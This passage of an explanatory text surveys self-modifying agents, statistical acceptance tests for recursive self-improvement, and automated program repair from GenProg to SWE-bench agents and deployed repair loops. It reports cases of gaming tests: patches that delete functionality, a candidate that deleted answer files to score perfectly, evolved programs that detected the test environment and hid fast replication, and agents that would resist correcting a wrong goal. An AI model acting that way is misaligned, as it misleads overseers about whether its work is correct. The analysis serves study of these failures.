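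Whether the agent will use the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose good play earns an average reward of 0.6, and an agent with nothing left to gain would play carelessly and earn 0.1.

| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that its play will change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
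| By its present goal, foreseeing that its play will change | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An agent of the first kind replaces its goal. An agent of the second kind rates keeping and replacing its goal as equally good, so it may replace it by accident. Only an agent of the third kind has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function.

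Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions still pursue it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a version of this for an agent that modifies itself only when the change strictly raises its expected value. According to Everitt and colleagues, that proof shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Their own result covers every optimal policy. It also doesn't rely on penalising self-modification, which would have ruled out harmless changes such as faster code that behaves the same way.

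The Gödel machine belongs to the third kind, because it can change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to its current one. In the improvement loops described earlier, the fitness function plays the role of the utility function. If a candidate can edit the tests and is then judged for deployment by the edited tests, the loop has the same defect as the first kind of agent. The comparison is limited because Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that plans optimally, while most improvement loops keep whatever scores well.

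### Replacing proof with statistics

Before he described the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on a method that undid self-modifications unless faster gains in reward followed them. The method relies on measurements, which can by chance make a change look better than it is. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine also judges new code by tests. Wu and colleagues asked how strict tests must be to keep the chance of ever accepting a harmful or ineffective change below a fixed limit.

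The theorem divides the permitted risk among the rounds. If the test in round t has at most a probability αₜ of passing a useless change, whatever happened in earlier rounds, and the αₜ add up to at most 5%, then the chance of ever accepting a useless change is at most 5%. This holds because the chance that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their chances. So with a probability of at least 95%, the system never gets worse on the chosen measure. The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, since a rule that rejects every change also satisfies it.

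The number of rounds can be unlimited if the allowances shrink fast enough. One possible schedule is

αₜ = 0.05 × 6/(π²t²),

which adds up to 5% because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The first round gets about 3%.

Now suppose that the candidate and the current version attempt the same n tasks. A task counts as 1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true value, supports acceptance if

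average difference > √(2 ln(1/αₜ)/n).

For an observed gain of five percentage points (0.05), n has to exceed 2 × ln(1/0.0304)/0.05², or about 2,800 tasks. Later rounds need more.

| Round | Allowed chance of error | Tasks needed for an observed gain of five points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 2,800 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 3,900 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 6,500 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 10,200 |

For comparison, the rule in *Self-Harness* can accept a candidate that solves a single extra task.

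With 2,800 tasks, a candidate whose true gain is exactly five points will still fail about half the time, because its observed gain will fall below five. About 9,200 tasks are enough to give it a 90% chance of passing in the first round, according to a formula in the same paper.

These numbers are high partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two versions disagree on every task. Real versions usually agree on most tasks, and an exact test can use that fact. Suppose both versions attempt 320 tasks, of which the candidate alone solves 40 and the current version alone solves 24, which is also a gain of five points. If the change were useless, a split at least this favorable to the candidate would occur at most 3.00% of the time. The candidate therefore just passes in round one, with about a ninth of the tasks that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

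### What the strictness costs

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that could change how finely it approximated the area under a curve. A rule that accepted any change that improved results on eight tasks adopted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. Their lifetime rule adopted none and ended up solving slightly more tasks (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% significance test in every round, with no lifetime limit, did just as well as the lifetime rule with fewer evaluations.

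In a second simulation, with 40 rounds per run, the lifetime rule let a useless change through in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with up to 4% for the ordinary test. But it also accepted fewer useful changes, with an average of 0.3 per run compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test when the larger improvements on offer were worth 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nearly all the errors it avoided were changes with no effect, so the lifetime guarantee prevented very little harm in these simulations.

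Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, relax the requirement. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, and it counts a change as bad only if it loses at least a set amount. They tested it on agents that revised their own harnesses over 30 rounds, with three benchmarks and two language models. There were 200 validation examples and 300 test examples for each benchmark. These are the averages over the six combinations:

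| Acceptance rule | Final gain in points | Accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Any higher validation score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| Separate statistical test in each round | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |
| Lifetime limit, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| Lifetime limit, Bernstein test | 0.0 | None accepted |

With 200 validation examples, a lifetime limit stops almost all improvement. The rule that accepted any higher score finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST, a gap that could be due to chance with five runs per combination. Nearly half of the changes it accepted brought no improvement, but they can't have done much lasting damage. However, its largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

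TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lose ten points or more. Three changes that each lose five points would all count as acceptable. Statisticians who studied updates to medical software in 2021 called this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep".

### When the same tasks are used again

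The theorems require fresh evidence in every round, but most systems reuse one validation set. Wu and colleagues prove that tasks can be redrawn at random from a fixed pool if the improver commits to a candidate before the draw. The guarantee then covers performance on that pool, not on new tasks, because the improver may have learned the pool's peculiarities from earlier results. Gao and colleagues correct for reuse by assuming a limit on how much it inflates scores, but they acknowledge that they can't calculate the exact value from data.

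The more freely a system can rewrite itself, the more evidence it needs to tell a better program from one that merely fits the tests. Suppose it can write any program of up to 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) and choose among them after seeing their validation scores. To be 95% sure that none of these programs scores more than five percentage points above its true ability, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 140,000 tasks. This bound is also loose, but the number of tasks it requires grows in proportion to the permitted length of the program.

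### A wrong goal or a biased sample

All these results take the goal as given. Schmidhuber's machine starts with a formal utility function, and Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent will keep its goal, not whether the goal is right. Wu and colleagues state that carefully accounting for errors can't fix a misspecified objective.

A goal inferred from logs can easily be wrong. In the earlier example of the function that reads amounts of money, candidate A returned zero whenever an error occurred. If the goal is to avoid errors, A does better than the current version on 53 tests and worse on none. Under the exact test, a useless change would do this well with a probability of 1 in 2⁵³, about one in nine quadrillion. A would pass in any of the first 16 million rounds under the schedule above, and a Gödel machine with that goal could adopt it too. An agent that satisfied Everitt and colleagues'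 condition would have no reason to correct the goal, because it would judge the correction by its present goal and see it as a loss.

Even with the right goal, a harmful change can pass if the sample is unrepresentative. Candidate B, which read every comma as a decimal point, fixed 41 of the tests and broke 15. A useless change would do that well in only about 1 case in 2,900, so B also passes easily. But in daily use it would break more calls than it fixed, because the tests over-represented failures. Testing on a log of failures violates the theorems' assumption that the tasks represent the work the system will do.

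## Laboratory experiments with evolved programs and patches

Researchers in genetic programming learned how a search behaves when its tests describe the goal imperfectly, mostly before language models could write useful code.

### One generation of genetic programming

Suppose the aim is a formula that turns 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 6 and 12. The search starts from random formulas built from the input x, whole numbers and arithmetic signs. The fitness function adds up how far each output is from its target, so a lower score is better.

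| Formula | Outputs for 1, 2 and 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x + x | 2, 4, 6 | 8 |
| x × x | 1, 4, 9 | 6 |
| x + 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 11 |

The computer stores each formula as a tree, with an operation at the top and its inputs on the branches below. The search can therefore replace any branch with another and still have a valid formula.

Selection decides which formulas become parents. One common method is a tournament, which draws a few formulas at random and picks the best. Good formulas get more offspring this way, though a mediocre one is sometimes picked.

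Suppose x + x and x × x become parents. Crossover swaps a branch of one with a branch of the other. If it swaps the second x in x + x with all of x × x, one offspring is x + x × x, which has no error, and the other is x, which has an error of 14, worse than either parent. Mutation then makes a small random change, such as turning a plus into a minus. The offspring form the next population, and the cycle repeats until a program scores well enough or time runs out.

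A real search rarely succeeds after one generation. It can also end with a wrong formula, because many formulas pass these three tests. For example, adding (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the right formula changes nothing at 1, 2 or 3, so both versions get the same fitness score. At 4, however, the new version gives 26 instead of 20.

### Evolving edits instead of programs

Genetic improvement starts with a working program, such as a web server, instead of evolving one from random code. Each member of the population is a modified version of that program.

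Early versions of GenProg, a tool that repairs a faulty program by rearranging its existing statements, stored a complete syntax tree for every candidate. This wasted memory because two candidates may differ in only a few lines. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), instead stored each candidate as a list of edits to the original program. A list might delete statement 12 and replace statement 81 with a copy of statement 44. An empty list represents the original program.

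Crossover joins the two parents' lists of edits and then drops each edit with a probability of one half, so an offspring can inherit edits to the same part of the program from both parents. Mutation adds another edit. On ten small programs from earlier work, the search found repairs 68% more often with the new representation and the new mutation and crossover rules together than with the old method.

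### How GenProg looks for a repair

GenProg needs the source code, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and other tests that pass. It first records which statements each test runs to decide where to make changes. A statement gets a weight of 1 if only failing tests run it, 0.1 if both failing and passing tests run it, and 0 if no test runs it.

These weights narrow the search less than they seem to. In the 2012 study, they added up to 110 for an average bug. For example, ten statements run only by failing tests and 1,000 shared statements would give that total. Each of the ten would be ten times as likely to change as a shared statement, but 91% of the edits would still go to shared code.

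After picking a statement, GenProg deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it, each with equal probability. Every statement it adds is copied from elsewhere in the program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly in another. The copied statement must use only variables that exist at its new location, and at least one test must execute the original statement. With these restrictions, fewer than 10% of candidates failed to compile, compared with an average of 32% in earlier work on other programs.

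Running thousands of tests on every candidate would take too long, so GenProg scores each one on all the originally failing tests, which count double, and a random 10% of the passing tests. Suppose a program passes 100 tests and fails one. The unpatched program scores 10 out of a possible 12, while a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the ten sampled tests scores 11. That patch is a good parent for new candidates, and a later edit may restore what it broke. GenProg then runs the full set of tests on the candidates with the best scores and stops when one passes every test.

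Le Goues and colleagues tested evolved patches on 105 defects in eight open-source C programs, which had a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. To avoid picking easy cases, they found the defects by searching each program's history for developers' changes that had made a failing test pass. They ran ten parallel searches for each defect, each with a population of 40 candidates and at most ten generations.

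GenProg reportedly repaired 55 of the 105 defects. Renting the computers cost $403, or $7.32 per repair, including the cost of the 50 failed searches. A successful search took 1.6 hours on average and an unsuccessful one 11.2 hours. The price doesn't include writing a test that exposes the bug or having a developer check the patch.

Le Goues and colleagues compared two GenProg repairs in detail with the developers' own. One was for a bug in Python, which handled the year "70" inconsistently. The developers removed 17 lines of special processing, along with a dictionary and a flag that those lines used. GenProg's patch removed the same 17 lines and worked equally well, but it left the unused dictionary and flag behind.

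### The 2015 reanalysis

The study counted a patch as a repair if the patched program passed the tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the published patches and checked whether the patched programs produced the right outputs. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives correct outputs for every input in the tests, and correct if it fixes the defect.

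| GenProg's results | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Nearly three quarters of the patches failed the tests when their outputs were compared properly. For example, 73 of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, a library that handles image files, checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means it ran without error. GenProg therefore accepted 137 libtiff patches that produced wrong output.

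The PHP tests had an odder fault. PHP is a programming language, and its test script is itself written in PHP. GenProg ran the script with the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could break the script meant to test it. If the script crashed in a certain way, the surrounding code counted the crash as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting a single statement or block of code, or making a function or the program stop early. Many of the tests made it easy for such patches to pass. If only the test that exposes a bug uses the affected feature, removing the feature makes every test pass. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-empty files. Another removed a faulty check for integer overflow in libtiff and brought back an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

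Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, slightly more than GenProg in both cases, so GenProg's evolutionary search had no advantage over systematic deletion on these defects. Deletion is occasionally the right repair, as in the Python date bug, which Kali also fixed.

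Better tests alone did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran the failed searches again. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those errors too, GenProg produced no patches.

They give two possible explanations. First, GenProg's search space may not contain the correct patch. A newer system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have built only 3 of those. Second, the fitness function may give the search too little guidance. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so there were no intermediate scores between the original program and a full fix. Without intermediate scores, a genetic search is close to random search.

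Qi and colleagues supply a test that exposes the error in each incorrect GenProg patch, so the judgement that a patch is wrong doesn't rest on opinion. The denominator of 105 defects is less reliable, because by their count 36 were deliberate changes to what the program does. For those, a repair tool had to guess a new feature from its test.

### Patches against independent tests

The reanalysis leaves open whether the trouble came mainly from poor test scripts. Smith, Barr and colleagues examined this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), using small programs they could test thoroughly. They collected 998 buggy versions of six homework assignments from an introductory programming course. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long.

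Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and Smith and colleagues made the other mostly with KLEE, a program that analyses code and generates inputs to exercise each branch. In the main experiment, they gave GenProg the instructor's tests and used the KLEE tests only to judge the result. In another experiment, they swapped the two.

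GenProg found at least one patch for 466 of the 778 programs that failed some of the instructor's tests. Every patch passed all the tests GenProg had been given, but the median patch passed only 75% of the independent tests. This gap measures patch overfitting. Programs that already passed most of their tests gained little, since GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix something.

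One assignment asked for the middle value of three numbers. GenProg used the six KLEE tests to repair a student's program that failed one of them, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1. The patch made the program return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. This is correct for 2, 0, 1 but not for 6, 2, 8, where the program now returned 8. None of the other five KLEE tests has a second number smaller than the first, so the patched program passed all six. It passed five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than before the repair.

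Tests that covered more of the program's behaviour led to better patches. The source of the tests also mattered a great deal. Patches made with the instructor's tests did much better on the KLEE tests than patches made with the KLEE tests did on the instructor's, although the KLEE tests covered every branch of the reference solution. Tests can run every line of a program without checking whether it does what it is meant to do, which is a risk for any improvement loop that generates its own tests.

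Two obvious remedies for overfitting hardly helped. Trimming unnecessary edits from a patch did not reduce it. Combining several GenProg patches for the same bug and returning the majority output did not reduce it either, because the patches tended to be wrong on the same inputs.

The students' own repairs also overfitted, and the difference between them and GenProg's was not statistically significant. The students are a weak standard of comparison, since they were beginners who could see how many tests had failed but not which ones. Small homework programs also differ from the software that GenProg was built for, so the 75% is little evidence of how much repairs would overfit in a web server.

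### How GenProg's developers responded

Le Goues and colleagues had already raised some of this criticism as a caveat in the 2012 paper. They wrote that developers must inspect every patch, and said they had not examined all 318 distinct patches themselves. They also pointed out that people make bad repairs, citing a survey of 2,000 operating system fixes that found 14% to 24% of them incorrect. They cited evidence that even a wrong patch can shorten a developer's work by showing where the bug is. Qi and colleagues agree on this last point and recommend using Kali's deletions to help locate bugs.

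This defence works for a tool that suggests patches, which is how GenProg's developers presented it, but not for a loop that installs any patch that passes. The count of 55 repairs needed correcting either way, because most of those defects had no patch that passed the defect's own tests. Qi and colleagues understood that the developers knew of the faulty scripts and were fixing them. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the crash problem in the PHP tests was gone, but the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

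Claire Le Goues, GenProg's lead author, later co-wrote the homework study, which cites the reanalysis and goes further by showing that patches overfit even when the tests are good. It recommends that every evaluation of a repair tool hold back some tests. *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, another 2015 paper, by Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, presents shared benchmarks for repair tools and stresses the need for a reliable way to tell whether a tool has repaired a defect.

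Other tools use logical inference to work out what a piece of code must compute to pass the tests, then construct code that computes it. Le, Thung, Le Goues and colleagues found in 2018 that these tools' patches also overfit, so overfitting is not limited to random edits. Any method that treats the tests as a complete description of the task will accept a program that does only what they check.

Information from outside the tests helped. Qi and colleagues describe Prophet, a system that learned from a large collection of human patches what successful repairs tend to look like and tried the most promising candidates first. Prophet produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, and GenProg for 2.

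### Making a program faster

Speed is easier to improve by evolution than a bug is to fix, because a program can get a little faster, while a single test either passes or fails. William Langdon and Mark Harman used genetic improvement on Bowtie2, a program of about 50,000 lines of C++ that matches short pieces of DNA to their place in a genome. In *Optimizing Existing Software with Genetic Programming* (2015), they report a version that ran 70 times faster on average and found slightly better matches.

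The new version of Bowtie2 was tuned to one kind of DNA data and tested on new examples of that kind. A laboratory with different data would need to test its speed and the quality of its matches again, since neither is certain to carry over. The claim about quality is also about an average, so some individual matches could be worse. The specialised version may be an excellent choice for a laboratory that processes millions of similar sequences, but it is not a general replacement for Bowtie2.

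### Programs that satisfied the letter of the goal

Evolution also exploits unnoticed mistakes in the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from researchers in the field, and several involve GenProg.

GenProg once had to repair a program that sorted lists of numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A test that also checked whether the output contained all the original numbers would have caught the error.

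Another experiment scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program, with nothing to compare against, gave full marks to it and the other candidates. The candidates needed to run where they could not reach the answer files, because a better scoring formula would not have prevented this failure.

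The computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. The population evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test environment and to stop replicating there, which kept the fast mutants from being removed. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, the programs evolved to use their faster copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance.

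Variants that happened to pass the test left more descendants, without any program intending to deceive anyone. Researchers remembered these cases because they were striking, so the anecdotes can't show how often such things happen. But they are evidence that programs adapt to an acceptance test as part of their environment, and that a test which works on the first generation may fail on the hundredth.

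### Patches written by language models

Repair systems now rarely work by copying statements around a program. Training on human code gives a language model far more of the outside information that helped Prophet, and the model can use the bug report as well as the tests to work out what the task is. Its patches that pass the tests are wrong much less often than GenProg's were, but researchers in 2025 and 2026 still found a substantial number of wrong ones.

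Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. It counts a task as solved if the patched program passes selected tests from the project. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu examined patches from three coding agents and found that 7.8% of those counted as correct failed the developers' full set of tests, only some of which the benchmark runs.

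Wang, Pradel and Liu then generated new tests to look for differences between each patch and the developers' own fix. Of the patches that passed, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix in some situation. A bug report often allows more than one solution, so a patch that differs isn't necessarily wrong. They read the patches that differed and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong, or about 8% of all passing patches. Together, the two problems had inflated the agents' success rates by 6.2 percentage points.

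GenProg did much worse, with 105 of its 110 plausible patches wrong, though the programs, bugs and tests were all different. The 8% is also closer to a minimum than an estimate, because it leaves out patches whose correctness was unclear and any errors that the new tests missed.

In *UTBoost* (2025), Yu and colleagues exposed bad patches on a larger scale by using a language model to write additional tests for SWE-bench. They identified 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. The language model helped to find patches that overfit the original tests, but somebody still has to verify that the new tests check for the right behaviour.

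METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench to review patches as if they were deciding whether to add them to the project. After adjusting for how often maintainers reject good human patches, METR reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This isn't an error rate, because maintainers also reject working code that is badly written or doesn't fit the project. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so current models may do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review.

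## Systems repaired from their own logs in daily use

Developers had already fixed most of the bugs in GenProg's experiments and in SWE-bench, so researchers could compare a patch with a human repair. A program that repairs itself in daily use has to handle whatever problems its users run into, with no human repair for comparison, so its owners have to judge afterwards whether the repairs helped.

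### Janus Manager's nights

Janus Manager, the rehabilitation centre's program that repaired its meeting-room search overnight, is the clearest early example of the full loop from logged failure to repair. More than 40 specialists and administrators used it to plan treatment, write up meetings and produce bills. Haraldsson and colleagues report that it had over 25,000 lines of Python, with 600 functions that averaged 26 lines each, and that nearly every function and class had its own tests.

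The centre began developing the program in March 2016 with a very small team, and the centre's employees kept asking for new features. The developers released poorly tested code and then spent their time fixing it. In September 2016 they added the nightly repairs.

A single statement wrapped around the whole program catches and logs exceptions during the day. At night, the program merges errors of the same type from the same place in the code and starts with the most frequent. One bug caused 36 of the 91 errors that users triggered in the first six months.

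The program next turns each failing input into tests. It makes 100 copies of the input and changes one value in each. For example, it may rewrite 7:00 PM as 19:00, reorder a date, add special characters to text or shift a whole number by up to three. It keeps the copies that raise the same exception and varies those again. It stops when a batch produces no more failures or when it has tried 1,000 copies.

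Over six months this procedure generated 408 tests, of which 29 remained after the developers removed duplicates. Sixteen of the 22 bugs were left with only one new test. A candidate therefore had to pass the function's existing tests and, in most cases, avoid one particular crash.

Like GenProg, the system searches for a repair among lists of edits. An edit can delete, copy, replace or swap lines, or change a single operator or constant. Each generation has 50 lists. Half are altered versions of lists from the previous generation, and lists that scored better are more likely to be chosen as parents. The other half are new and random, which keeps the population varied. Haraldsson and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method may miss a repair that needs several edits if no part of it helps by itself.

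The search stops when a candidate passes every test, or shortly before the staff arrive. In the morning the developers get a report with the errors, the new tests and the possible fixes. If several fixes pass, the report recommends the one with the fewest edits.

In six months the system found fixes for 22 bugs:

| Type of exception | What usually causes it | Bugs | Errors users triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
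| ValueError | A value in a form the code can't use | 9 | 21 |
| TypeError | The wrong kind of value | 6 | 48 |
| IndexError | A position beyond the end of a list | 4 | 13 |
| UnicodeDecodeError | Text that Python can't decode | 3 | 9 |

No bug needed more than 500 candidates, and the suggested fixes each contained one to five edits. The developers accepted 14 of them unchanged, removed unnecessary edits from 4 and changed 4 by hand.

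These repairs were easy to find because the functions were short. Half of each generation was random, so random sampling alone might have found many of them too, but Haraldsson and colleagues don't report a comparison with it.

One of the fixes concerned a function that read a time of day from a form. The relevant part of the line was

`datetime.datetime.strptime(form['occurance'], '%H:%M')`

and the search replaced it with

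`datetime.datetime.strptime(form['occurance'], '%H:%M:%S')`

The old line accepted only hours and minutes, so it crashed when the time included seconds. A programmer would have added the three missing characters, but the search replaced the whole line with a similar one from elsewhere in the program. With the new line, Python raises an exception if the seconds are missing, which would matter if any other part of the program still sent times without them. The developers changed this fix before accepting it, but the paper doesn't describe how.

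The new tests check only that the exception is gone, so they would not have caught a wrong time. The developers considered the 22 fixes reasonable, but nobody ran independent tests on them like the ones that exposed GenProg's bad patches.

### What the halved maintenance cost is compared with

Haraldsson and colleagues report that the nightly repairs roughly halved the cost of maintaining the program. The developers now only have to check suggested fixes instead of finding and fixing every bug themselves. This plausibly saves time, but the size of the saving is uncertain because there was no similar program without nightly repairs to compare against.

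The comparison with earlier months is also biased in the loop's favor. The developers introduced the loop because bugs were taking up so much of their time, and things would probably have improved after such a bad period anyway. Less new code also usually means fewer new bugs, and the program's growth had already slowed from about 20 lines a week in the first months to 15 in the weeks before the loop started, while new features were getting smaller.

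To measure the working hours saved, the centre could have shown developers the suggested fix for a randomly chosen half of the logged bugs and compared the hours spent on each half. With 22 bugs, though, only a large difference would have been distinguishable from chance.

The paper also claims that no other bugs turned up after release in those six months. This is weak evidence that there were none, because no one looked for them systematically. A treatment report with a wrong total, for example, would have counted as a bug only if an employee had noticed it and told the developers. One of the paper's four authors also worked at the centre, so the claim comes partly from the software's operator.

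### SapFix at Facebook

Facebook's SapFix worked on much larger programs, but the crashes it tried to fix came from a testing tool, Sapienz, instead of from users. Sapienz examined the code of Facebook's Android apps, including Instagram and Messenger, and produced hundreds of bug reports a month that identified the lines at fault. Unlike logs of daily use, automated testing means engineers can fix a crash before any user meets it, but effort may go to crashes no user would ever have caused.

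SapFix could make a patch by reversing all or part of the code change that had introduced the crash, applying a template based on engineers' earlier fixes, or trying small changes to the statement that crashed. An engineer then had to approve the patch before it went into service.

While SapFix was still in development, Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* reported that human reviewers had accepted some of SapFix's patches and that these were in production. The company also reported that developers had fixed the problem in about three quarters of Sapienz's bug reports. This figure shows that developers found the crash reports worth acting on, but it does not measure how many of SapFix's patches they accepted.

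The number of accepted patches is an imperfect measure of how much a repair tool helps. Marginean, Bader and colleagues (2019) concluded in *SapFix* that automated repair can work at scale in industry, but that developers may prefer to copy a proposed fix and make it their own. The count leaves out the tool's help when an engineer rejects a patch and then submits nearly the same code under her own name. It can also be too high if busy reviewers approve patches that only hide the crash.

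### Compiling a warehouse's procedures into tools

Amazon has deployed a more recent version of the loop at a warehouse that packs and ships orders. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles alarms at the outbound dock, where packages are sorted and loaded. A blocked conveyor there can hold up the operations behind it within minutes.

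The agent follows a written procedure with 44 checks and 19 possible actions, which range from sending a warning to shutting down a robot. In the original version, a language model wrote new code for each check, usually over 10 to 20 rounds of writing and running code. It solved the same problem again at every alarm, and not always in the same way. Sometimes it used a measurement that was similar to the one in the procedure but not the same.

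The new version prepares a tool for each check in advance:

1. An agent carries out the check on three past cases. The system records its code, the data it received and whether it reached the right verdict.
2. A language model writes a tool from the text of the procedure and these execution traces.
3. The system runs the tool on the search set, which has 100 to 200 cases with known answers. If any fail, the model first diagnoses the failures and then rewrites the tool, for up to three rounds.
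4. The version with the best score on the search set goes into the library.

The known answers come from a separate program whose logic Amazon's experts specified. Kujanpää and colleagues scored each tool on a second set of cases that the tool-making model had not seen. A tool passed only if it got every case in that set right.

| What the tool-making model had | Tools that passed |
|---|---|
| Written procedure only | 75.7% |
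| Procedure and execution traces | 84.9% |
| Procedure and rounds of testing and repair | 89.3% |
| All three | 94.5% |

The traces helped because the procedure leaves out details that people can look up, such as the names of data fields and what to do about missing values. But a weaker model, Qwen3 235B, scored 74.2% with the procedure alone and 71.6% with the traces added, and it sometimes drew wrong conclusions from the traces about the format of the data.

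#### Speed and errors

In production, the tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%. The 99th-percentile time, within which the agent finishes 99% of alarms, fell by 41%. Both versions used the same model, so a better model can't explain the difference. If the two versions handled alarms from different periods, a change in the alarms could explain part of it, but probably not most, because the agent wrote far less code with the tools and its total output fell by 58%.

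Amazon measured reliability on 1,500 historical alarms with known answers. With the model Qwen3 32B, the agent made mistakes on 2.8% of them when it wrote fresh code and on 1.8% when it used the tools. With GLM-4.5-Air, the rate fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. Each drop amounts to 14 or 15 fewer mistakes. The "up to 53%" in the paper's summary is the relative reduction for GLM-4.5-Air.

Kujanpää and colleagues trained the agents with and without tools separately, so the training rather than the tools could have caused the improvement. To check, they switched off the tools in the Qwen agent trained to use them. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.9%, close to the 97.2% of the agent trained without tools, so the tools probably caused the gain.

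The same library also worked unchanged for both models. This suggests that gains may carry over, although the alarms all came from the same kind of work. Kujanpää and colleagues state that they have deployed the method on only one application.

#### A repair that made a tool worse

The repair rounds once replaced nearly correct code with worse code that scored better. The code was for a check that has to confirm a conveyor belt is empty enough before the agent recommends moving staff away from it. For each quarter of the belt, the procedure requires averaging the readings from the five minutes before the latest one, and excludes readings more than ten minutes old.

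The first version of the tool did almost exactly that, but it failed six tests because it left out a reading that fell on the five-minute boundary. Two rounds later, the tool averaged everything from the last ten minutes. It failed fewer tests than the first version but no longer followed the procedure. This is patch overfitting in a tool built for real use, and it happened even though there were many tests and their answers were correct.

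Four of the 44 checks caused almost all the remaining failures. In three of them, neither the procedure nor the test cases covered certain rare values. In the fourth, the belt check, the procedure's wording was ambiguous. In a separate experiment with a stronger model, Kujanpää and colleagues added cases for the rare values and clarified the wording, and the pass rate rose to 99.9%. Automatic repair could not have settled what the ambiguous sentence meant, because only the people who wrote the procedure knew.

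#### Faults that raised no error

The tools have handled over 5,000 live alarms. The system logs the version, input and output of every call, including successful ones. A monitoring agent reviews these logs in batches, which has helped uncover faults that an error log like Janus Manager's would have missed.

In one case, a data source changed from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. A tool that compares the number with a threshold would then give wrong verdicts without raising an exception. The monitoring agent detected the shift in values. In another case, a data source counted every event so far, when the procedure required only those still in progress. The tool had passed its tests before release, but in service it returned "true" suspiciously often.

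A third fault did raise an error, but only after the switch to tools. One data field had a different type in production than in the test environment. When the agent wrote new code for every alarm, the code adapted to whichever type it found, so the people who ran the system did not see the mismatch. The tool ran the same code every time and raised the same exception, which made the mismatch easy to locate.

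To correct a tool, the system repeats the generation and repair steps. The new version goes into service only after it passes the second set of cases, which then serves as a validation set, and a person has reviewed it. Before a new version of the whole agent takes over, it also runs alongside the current one on live alarms without affecting anything, and people review the cases where the two disagree.

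Every call records the tool's version, so the operators can return to an earlier one by changing a setting. Kujanpää and colleagues report that they have not needed to. This is reassuring about faults that the monitoring can detect, but a tool that is wrong on a rare kind of alarm might not change the overall pattern of outputs enough for anyone to notice. They say they can't guarantee that the system would catch every failure without human review.

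### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Logs can also reveal waste, even when nothing fails. In a data centre, a computer may run out of memory while half its processors are idle. Those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them without memory.

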